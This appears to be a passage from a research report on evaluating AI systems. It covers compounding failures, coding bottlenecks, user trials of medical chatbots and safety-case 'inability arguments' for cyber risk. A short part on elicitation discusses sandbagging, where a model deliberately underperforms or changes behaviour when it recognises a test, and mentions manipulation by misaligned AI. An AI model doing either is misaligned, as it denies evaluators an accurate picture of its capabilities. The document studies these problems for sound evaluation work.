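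The failures were not independent. On one task the agent could not obtain a dataset, so it also failed the requirements for significance testing and cross-validation (repeated testing on different parts of the data). When one cause produces several failures on the same task, the failures are spread over fewer tasks, so the agent should complete more tasks than the chain calculation predicts. It completed four, slightly more than the predicted three, but 40 tasks are far too few to detect such a small difference.

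Many of the missing steps were more tedious than difficult. The most common gap, on 16 tasks, was a lack of repeated experiments and statistical tests of the results. The agent was usually good at building the main method, although on 11 tasks its work lacked a central component, in some cases because it could not get a model or dataset it needed. A test of whether the agent could implement a new method would have missed many of the reasons its projects were incomplete.

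The system's harness inspects results and sends faulty work back for repair. One project went through 79 steps, 25 of them repairs, and met all 16 of its requirements. Another took 75 steps and met only 10 of 15. Across the 40 tasks, Li and colleagues found no correlation between the number of steps and the score. Repairs may still help, since harder tasks need more of them, which could hide the benefit. But no number of repairs will help if a task requires a model the agent cannot access.

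### When one step limits the amount of work

A step can also hold a system back by being slow. If the model can decide 2,000 claims a day and the clerks can confirm 300, only 300 payments go out each day. Doubling the model's speed only lengthens the queue. We multiply the steps' success rates to get the system's reliability, but the slowest step limits its throughput, the amount of work it finishes in a given time.

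Programming provides the best data, because AI has made writing code much faster while people still do much of the later work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, and supervised agents edit files while the programmer watches. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

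| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With autonomous agents added, all the tools together increased commits by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but people's total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any of the four.

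Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each layer of output combines the layer below with further effort, such as reviewing. The model's *elasticity of substitution* measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the scarcer input limits output, as with the clerks. They estimate 0.25, which is not far from zero. By their estimates, if people put the same effort as before into all the later steps, even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59 per cent and the number of releases by about 9 per cent.

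They describe this model as highly stylised, and they fitted it only to autocomplete. Supervised agents raised the output of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts, probably because they help with those steps too. Developers also chose when to adopt the AI tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, so a small part of the measured effects may have nothing to do with AI. Even so, the 180 per cent rise in commits came with a far smaller rise in finished software.

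A company can also avoid a bottleneck by changing the slow step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When the researchers compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, their cautious estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times.

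The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company turned to automatic review, and the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

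More faults may have got through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He, Agarwal and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and any code that has merely become harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

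Other projects show some of the same decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for all kinds of pull request. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few very active contributors may therefore account for it.

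Speeding up one step can change the reliability of another. The clerks' 90 per cent success rate in the claims assistant holds for the number of claims they were handling when the insurer measured it. If a faster model sends them twice as many, they must either let a queue build up or spend less time on each claim. If they hurry, the insurer has to measure their success rate again before calculating the system's.

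## What changes when people are part of the system

The clerk in the claims assistant only checks a summary and confirms a payment. In many other systems, people decide what to tell the model, interpret its reply and choose whether to act on it. A good answer can be lost at any of these points. A test of the model alone cannot detect this, because the tester supplies complete information and marks the answer directly.

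Randomised trials can measure how a system affects the performance of people who use it. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and then compare how they do. Three recent trials in medicine and biology also recorded intermediate results, which help to show where a strong model's advantage was lost.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

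In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had a medical problem, using ten written cases such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

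Some participants discussed the case with one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
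| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition in somewhat under half of cases, and its odds of doing so (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times those of the people with models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and about 43 per cent of all answers on that part were right. The models on their own were also much weaker at this choice than at naming conditions, averaging 56.3 per cent.

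The first drop in the table comes from what participants told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with the headache case, which was a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

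The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as it received more details. In another, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The second drop comes from how participants used the replies. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were relevant. Participants then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

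The scoring probably exaggerates this second drop. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that suggested several had more chances to be right than a participant who named one. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Recruiting over a thousand people is slow, so evaluators would like a quicker test that predicts the same result. Bean and colleagues tried two, the first of which was a set of 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, chosen to cover the same conditions as the ten cases. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. Several times, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a case while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants using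 it got that case right.

The second substitute was a simulated user. The researchers gave GPT-4o a case, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did.

The simulation also failed to show which cases people would find hard, so an evaluator could not correct its optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating real users' success on each case to simulated users' success. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did ten points better on one case than on another, real users did too. For naming conditions, the slope was −0.01 for GPT-4o and Command R+ and −0.17 for Llama 3, so the simulation showed no sign of predicting real users' results. For choosing what to do, it was between 0.20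 and 0.33, with wide margins of error. Simulated users also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

A trial in China had somewhat more encouraging results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested whether short video lessons help people to use a medical chatbot. All 2,113 participants used the chatbot, and about half also received the lessons. The researchers scored each conversation for how well the person understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a gain of 0.61. In an earlier experiment with simulated patients, the lessons also helped, but the gain was 1.25, about twice the gain with real people.

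Real people also had a problem that simulated patients could not have. In a pilot study in rural areas, only four of ten people in the mountainous regions finished their consultation, because the network connection was too poor. The developers fixed this before the trial.

Simulated users are still an inexpensive way to find faults early. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient, the developer learns about the problem without putting anyone at risk. But a good result with simulated users is weak evidence that real users will do well.

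### Whether newer models would do better

Participants in the British trial used the models between August and October 2024, so those models are now old. A newer model might ask about the missing symptoms and give a shorter, clearer answer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether real users would benefit.

A relevant condition came up in roughly 69 per cent of conversations, and participants named one in at most 34.5 per cent of cases, so they passed on at most about half of the good suggestions. If a new model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and participants still passed on only half of them, they would be right about half of the time, roughly level with the control group. To help people more than a search engine does, the new model would also have to communicate its suggestions better, perhaps by offering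 fewer wrong alternatives.

Some tests of newer systems have used written messages instead of real patients. Ranji (2026), in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, describes one such test of ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeking care within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed this up by comparing exam-style questions with messages worded as a patient might write them, using models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It found that part of the measured failure comes from the format of the test. A failure rate from written cases may therefore be too high or too low for real use.

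*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the difference between a benchmark case, which someone has already organized, and what a patient first says. Doctors close this gap by interviewing the patient. The paper proposes testing directly whether models can close it too, for instance by checking whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice. This would be a better component test than an exam, but it still wouldn't show whether patients answer the questions or follow the advice.

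### Clinicians in Kenya

A system can avoid some of these difficulties if its users have medical training and don't have to write to the model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such a system in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read their notes on each patient as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

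The advice was good. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 49.4 per cent of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4 per cent as mostly so, and 4.2 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. However, the clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent, and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4 per cent of cases.

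The written records improved. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate, the notes complete and the treatment plan suitable when the clinical officer had the system, with odds about 1.7 times as high on each. But the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the system (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). Treatment failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

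Those raw rates slightly favour the control group, but the trial's main estimate favours the system. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure with the system were 0.77 times the odds without it. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the system and 401 without, and another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had the system, the raw rates will make the system look worse than it is.

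The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Since it includes 1, which would mean no effect, the result is not statistically significant. The system may still help, because the interval also includes a reduction of nearly half. In absolute terms, the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer.

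Failures were so rare that the trial was too small to settle whether the advice reduces them. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving, from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. A fall from 20 to 15 would still be well worth having for advice that costs four cents a patient. But if that were the true effect, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time, on its own planning assumptions. Two other features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit: clinical officers in the same clinic could share what they had learned, and the clinics already audited their care and gave staff regular feedback. The result does make a large benefit unlikely, including the kind a reader might expect from advice that experts approve of 92 per cent of the time.

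### Novices in a laboratory

The third trial had a more severe version of the same statistical problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks alone. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use the best models available in the summer of 2025, which outscored experts on several biology benchmarks.

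Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for about 40 and 19 per cent respectively. With only nine successes, the trial had just a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore quite plausible, but a very large one is unlikely for novices with these models.

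People who used the models more did not do noticeably better on the one task with enough successes to analyse. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions using the right technical terms. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, which was not enough to remove this difficulty. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

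The result applies to these users and tools. Hong and colleagues warn that it does not estimate the worst case, since newer models, more practised users or a better harness could do more.

### Trials in which the benefit carried through

A chatbot shortened specialist consultations at two hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes before the appointment and wrote a report, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. Consultations then took 3.14 minutes on average, 28.7 per cent less than the 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot. Patients who used it also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The results were just as good when patients used the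 chatbot without help from staff.

The specialists rated the chatbot's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for usefulness and the control group's at 1.73, but this comparison favors the chatbot because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial's main outcomes were time and experience, not health. The specialists' notes did not differ detectably between patients who had used the chatbot and those who had not, so there is little sign that it changed medical decisions.

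A much smaller trial found a large gain in accuracy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed a few cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. On one rare disease, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model were right, and none of the others were.

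Unlike these two trials, the British one required members of the public, without training, to decide which symptoms mattered and to judge whether a suggested diagnosis fitted. Tao and colleagues' chatbot asked the questions, so patients did not need to know which symptoms were important, and a specialist read the result. The students were not describing their own symptoms, and had enough training to judge whether a suggested diagnosis fitted the case.

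Medical training alone is not enough, though. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without, and another in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI did better alone. The clinical officers in Kenya were also trained, but they often set aside advice that the panel thought sound.

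The researchers' choice of outcome also matters. A report that already contains the patient's history can shorten a consultation almost automatically. In Kenya too, the quality of the notes, which was the outcome closest to the model's output, clearly improved. Recovery within two weeks depends on many things besides the consultation, including the illness itself and whether the patient takes the medicine. The five trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest explanations. To establish one, researchers would have to vary a single condition, as Li and colleagues did with their lessons.

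### What only a test with users can measure

A test of the model alone has no control group, so it cannot show whether people are better off with the system than without it. Comparing people who used the models with people who used a search engine showed that the model users did worse, even though the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases.

Tests with users are slow, which is a serious drawback. The British trial finished collecting data in October 2024, but *Nature Medicine* didn't publish it until February 2026, when much newer models were available. A developer can repeat a component test on a new model within days. An old trial is more useful if it recorded each stage separately, because some of its findings are about people. A new model may well name more conditions correctly, but patients will probably still leave out symptoms unless prompted.

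The insurer could run a small trial of this kind with its clerks, using several hundred old claims, including some the model had decided wrongly. Each clerk would see the model's decision for a random half of the claims and judge the other half from the documents alone. The results would show how many of the model's mistakes the clerks catch, and whether seeing its decision makes them more likely to approve a wrong payment.

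## Whether failing the hard task shows that the system is incapable

The insurer also has to worry about people who use AI against it. A dishonest clinic could ask a language model to invent patient records for scans that never took place. Suppose that a tester has a model write 200 such records, the insurer's senior assessors recognise every one as false, and the insurer concludes that the model cannot help anyone to obtain false payments. This is the rule-out argument, and it has four premises:

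- *Every route needs the core task.* Nobody can obtain a false payment without a convincing false record.
- *The test drew out the model's best performance.* The model did not fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a fault in the test.
- *Nothing else supplies what is missing.* No tool, person or other model can make up for the model's weakness.
- *Nothing relevant changes later.* The model, the harnesses people put it in and the insurer's own checks all stay as they were.

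### Why failure can show more than success

If every route to a false payment needs a convincing record, and the model writes one in at most 1 per cent of attempts, then at most 1 per cent of attempts will succeed, however good the clinic is at everything else. The insurer can therefore show that attempts will rarely succeed by measuring this one step, as long as it is necessary. If the model does write convincing records, the insurer has to measure every other step too before concluding that attempts will succeed, because any of them may still fail.

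Even 200 failures in a row do not rule out a 1.5 per cent chance that the model writes a convincing record on any given attempt, because a model with that success rate would fail every attempt in about one in twenty tests of that length. If a clinic then sent in 100 false claims, each with an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being paid, the insurer would have a 78 per cent chance of paying at least one. Any conclusion that the model is incapable therefore has to state how many attempts it covers.

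### The 2024 safety-case template

Developers have used this argument to justify releasing their models. Some now set it out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An early sketch of a safety case for AI, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), claimed that a system was incapable of causing serious harm even if it tried.

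*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such a case in detail for cyberattacks. It calls the reasoning an *inability argument*, because the claim is that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. Developers at the time largely relied on this argument, whether or not they said so.

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims that a test can settle. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest scenarios, since a model that cannot help with them is unlikely to help with harder ones.

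Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which should predict how well a model would do the real task. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find text hidden in a practice system. The tester then compares the model's results with people's. In this scenario, the claim holds if the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

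Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons why the argument could fail. For example, testers cannot list kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them. By including this monitoring, they concede that tests alone cannot show that every route needs the tested skills.

Later work extended the method to other harms. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes two ways to assess whether a model can manipulate people. One is to test this directly, which requires human participants. The other is to show that the model lacks a skill manipulation is thought to need, whether strategic planning, awareness of its own situation, or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). The indirect approach is cheaper, but it fails if the model can manipulate people without that skill.

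By 2026 some researchers were moving away from inability arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind. It finds many defeaters that would invalidate a case based only on inability. They weaken the new case less, since it relies mainly on safeguards and control of the model, and the paper finds strong grounds for dropping the inability argument altogether.

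### Whether the test drew out the best performance

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. Goemans and colleagues expect the most demanding form of elicitation to include trying many prompts, giving the model tools and a good harness, and training it further on examples of the task. Testers should stop only when they know of nothing else that would predictably bring a large improvement.

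A capable system can fail a task because the test rejects correct work, and even the best elicitation cannot fix that. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked all 731 tasks in a programming benchmark and had to repair or remove 480. One task was to list the applications on a computer. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions never told the agent to drop the ending from "Sample.app", so reasonable solutions failed. For 27 tasks, they compared results before and after correcting the instructions. Every system had failed 18 of them before the correction, and all the leading systems now solve 15, so the earlier failures did not show that the tasks were beyond current models.

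A harness can also hold a model back. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the benchmark's publisher, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

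The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. An older OpenAI model showed the same effect. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI turned on two settings that retain the model's reasoning and shorten long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

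Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, notes that the Standard harness is the same for every developer, while the adapter is specific to OpenAI. The Standard score is therefore fairer for comparing models from different companies. But ruling out a dangerous capability requires the higher score, because someone who wants to cause harm can choose whichever harness works best.

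A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They suggested checking for it by training the model further on the task, because such training would make it hard for a model to keep its performance low. The check can miss an ability if the training examples are poor or if the model solves the task in a way the testers did not think of. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still lists the possibility that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as an open problem.

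### How much the harness usually matters

Researchers measure the influence of harnesses by running several models in several harnesses and splitting the *variance* of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Here is an invented example:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 |

The overall average is 60. Model A averages 70 and model B averages 50, so the model effects are +10 and −10. The harnesses average 55 and 65, so their effects are −5 and +5. If only these effects mattered, model A would score 75 in harness 2. It scores 80, and the extra 5 points are an *interaction*, because harness 2 suits model A better than model B. Squaring each effect and summing over the four scores gives 400 for the model, 100 for the harness and 100 for the interaction. The model accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and the harness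 and the interaction for one-sixth each.

Researchers can also divide up the variation in results across single attempts at single tasks. Some of this variation also comes from the task, since some tasks are harder for every model, and some comes from luck in each attempt.

Published results seem to conflict about how much the harness matters. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, and found that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and found that the task explained 32 per cent of the variance, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest was variation between attempts.

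*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports very large harness effects, using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another. Changing the harness also lowered GPT-5's score from 46 to 12 per cent and shifted o4-mini's by nearly 48 percentage points.

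Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks from the same leaderboard to see whether different harnesses rank models in the same order. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the result was 0.15 for a web browsing benchmark and 0.85 for a scientific programming benchmark. The margins of error are wide (from almost 0 to 0.58 for the browsing benchmark) because most benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

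These results can all be true. The 0.3 per cent figure describes single attempts, in which task difficulty and luck outweigh everything else. Wang and colleagues instead split scores averaged over many tasks. Splitting the average scores in Dan and colleagues' study the same way gives about 80 per cent to the model and 20 per cent to the harness and its interaction with the model, which is close to the quarter that Wang and colleagues found.

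How much a model's score changes between harnesses depends on how different the harnesses are and how much room the model has to improve. The leaderboard compared SWE-Agent, a harness for software engineering, with a general-purpose one. Dan and colleagues compared three harnesses that all work well for programming, and two of their models solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks with each harness, so their scores could hardly rise. The weakest model, Inkling, had scores that varied more, from 84.1 to 91.6 per cent.

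Agreement between rankings depends on something else again. A harness that adds 20 points to every model's score leaves the order unchanged, so only the interaction can disturb it. With a large number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues' measure becomes

agreement = V_M ÷ (V_M + V_MH)

where V_M is the variance between models and V_MH is the variance due to the interaction. If these are 4 and 1, the agreement is 0.8. If the models are more alike, so that V_M is only 0.25, the same interaction reduces the agreement to 0.2. A benchmark can therefore have large swings and stable rankings, or small swings and unstable ones.

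None of these averages can show that a particular model is incapable. Ruling out a capability depends on the best result any available harness can produce, and it concerns models near the bottom of the scale, whereas Dan and colleagues studied models near the top. A model that scores zero in three harnesses might still succeed in a fourth, even though the choice among those three accounts for none of the variance. Adding tasks helps little. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by at most 0.10.

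Limiting the number of tokens a model can use in a test can make its score depend more on the harness. Kimi K3, one of the models in Dan and colleagues' study, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with nearly the same success rate. If a tester had allowed only 2 million tokens per task, the model would probably have scored much lower in the second harness.

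### Whether something else supplies what is missing

In the earlier chemistry experiment, a harness turned failure into success by dividing up the work, but the models still did each stage. In other systems, ordinary software does the part the model cannot do.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a benchmark called ComtradeBench. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated database that returns duplicates and sometimes fails to respond. In the original harness, fixed code repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, because invented records earned as much as correct ones if their format was right.

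Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then left all these decisions to the model and marked its answers against the correct records. The best of eight models scored 0.974 out of 1, and two scored zero. In the original harness, those two had been indistinguishable from the others, because the code did the work almost perfectly for all of them. A tester who saw only the zeros might have concluded that no system built on these two models could collect the records. Their failure was partly mechanical, since the weakest models also had trouble copying out the cleaned records at the end.

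Another model can also supply an ability the system lacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a programming benchmark on which adding a second agent that only searches the code raised scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of two models. The combined system can be unsafe even if each model is safe on its own.

People are the hardest source of help to rule out. The novices in the biology trial gained little measurable benefit from models, but an expert might need the model for only one step and do the rest alone. Goemans and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could build an agent that does more than the attacker could by conversing with the model, so testers should evaluate such agents separately. A government might also train the model on a collection of software weaknesses that the testers do not have. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold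 for concern well below the level of real danger, so that some improvement after the test does not immediately make the model dangerous.

### Whether every route needs the core task

The model in the insurer's test could not write a convincing false record, but a clinic would not need one if it altered the account number on a genuine claim. If the model always fails to write a convincing false record but successfully alters a claim in 5 per cent of attempts, it can still obtain false payments at that rate. Even a perfectly conducted test of false records would miss this ability.

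Cyberattacks also have many possible routes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models both on separate tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, and on whole simulated attacks. It published results for two models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the separate tasks and estimated the time for the others. The simulated attacks take place in *cyber ranges*, which are copies of small company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete.

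GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest separate tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a token limit. But it completed the 32-step attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

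GPT-5.5's lower rate on the long attack is unsurprising, because an agent that got each of 32 steps right 96 per cent of the time, independently, would finish only 27 per cent of attempts. Ruling out a capability depends more on whether a model that failed the separate tasks would also have failed the attack. This follows only if the attack needs the same skills, and AISI says that its separate tasks cover only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks. A model may also fail a difficult exercise and still get through a network that has an easier weakness.

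Failure in the range would be better evidence of inability, because the range lets the model try any route the network offers. The range is also easier than a real attack in some respects, since the networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access. A model that cannot finish under these conditions is unlikely to manage the same kind of attack on a similar but well-defended network, and this inference does not require guessing which skill is essential.

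Even then, ten attempts are too few to rule out much. A model with a 25 per cent chance of completing an attack would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18. Failure on the range is also weak evidence about other kinds of attack, such as tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

AISI designed its tests of separate tasks to track progress, and they would need changes before anyone could use them to rule out a capability. To compare models over time, AISI uses a simple harness and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. In the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve with more.

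### When a rule-out lapses

Failures can go out of date within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. By September, Astra had reached 62.7 per cent even in the less favourable harness. Cyber tests show similar progress. AISI said that the best models of two years before could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

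A developer might try to calculate how long a rule-out will last. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, the time until they can do a task of length N is

d × log₂(N ÷ L)

where L is the length they can manage now. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A task of eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. In November 2025, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months, which would put eight-hour tasks about 39 months away. Its estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months, which reduces the wait to 23 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A developer who had relied on either forecast would have kept the rule-out for too long.

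A model can also change while keeping its name. The first completion of Cooling Tower came from a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had originally tested. A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore has to specify the exact version, and a changed version needs a new test.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what can happen when a developer no longer trusts a rule-out. Under the company's safety policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

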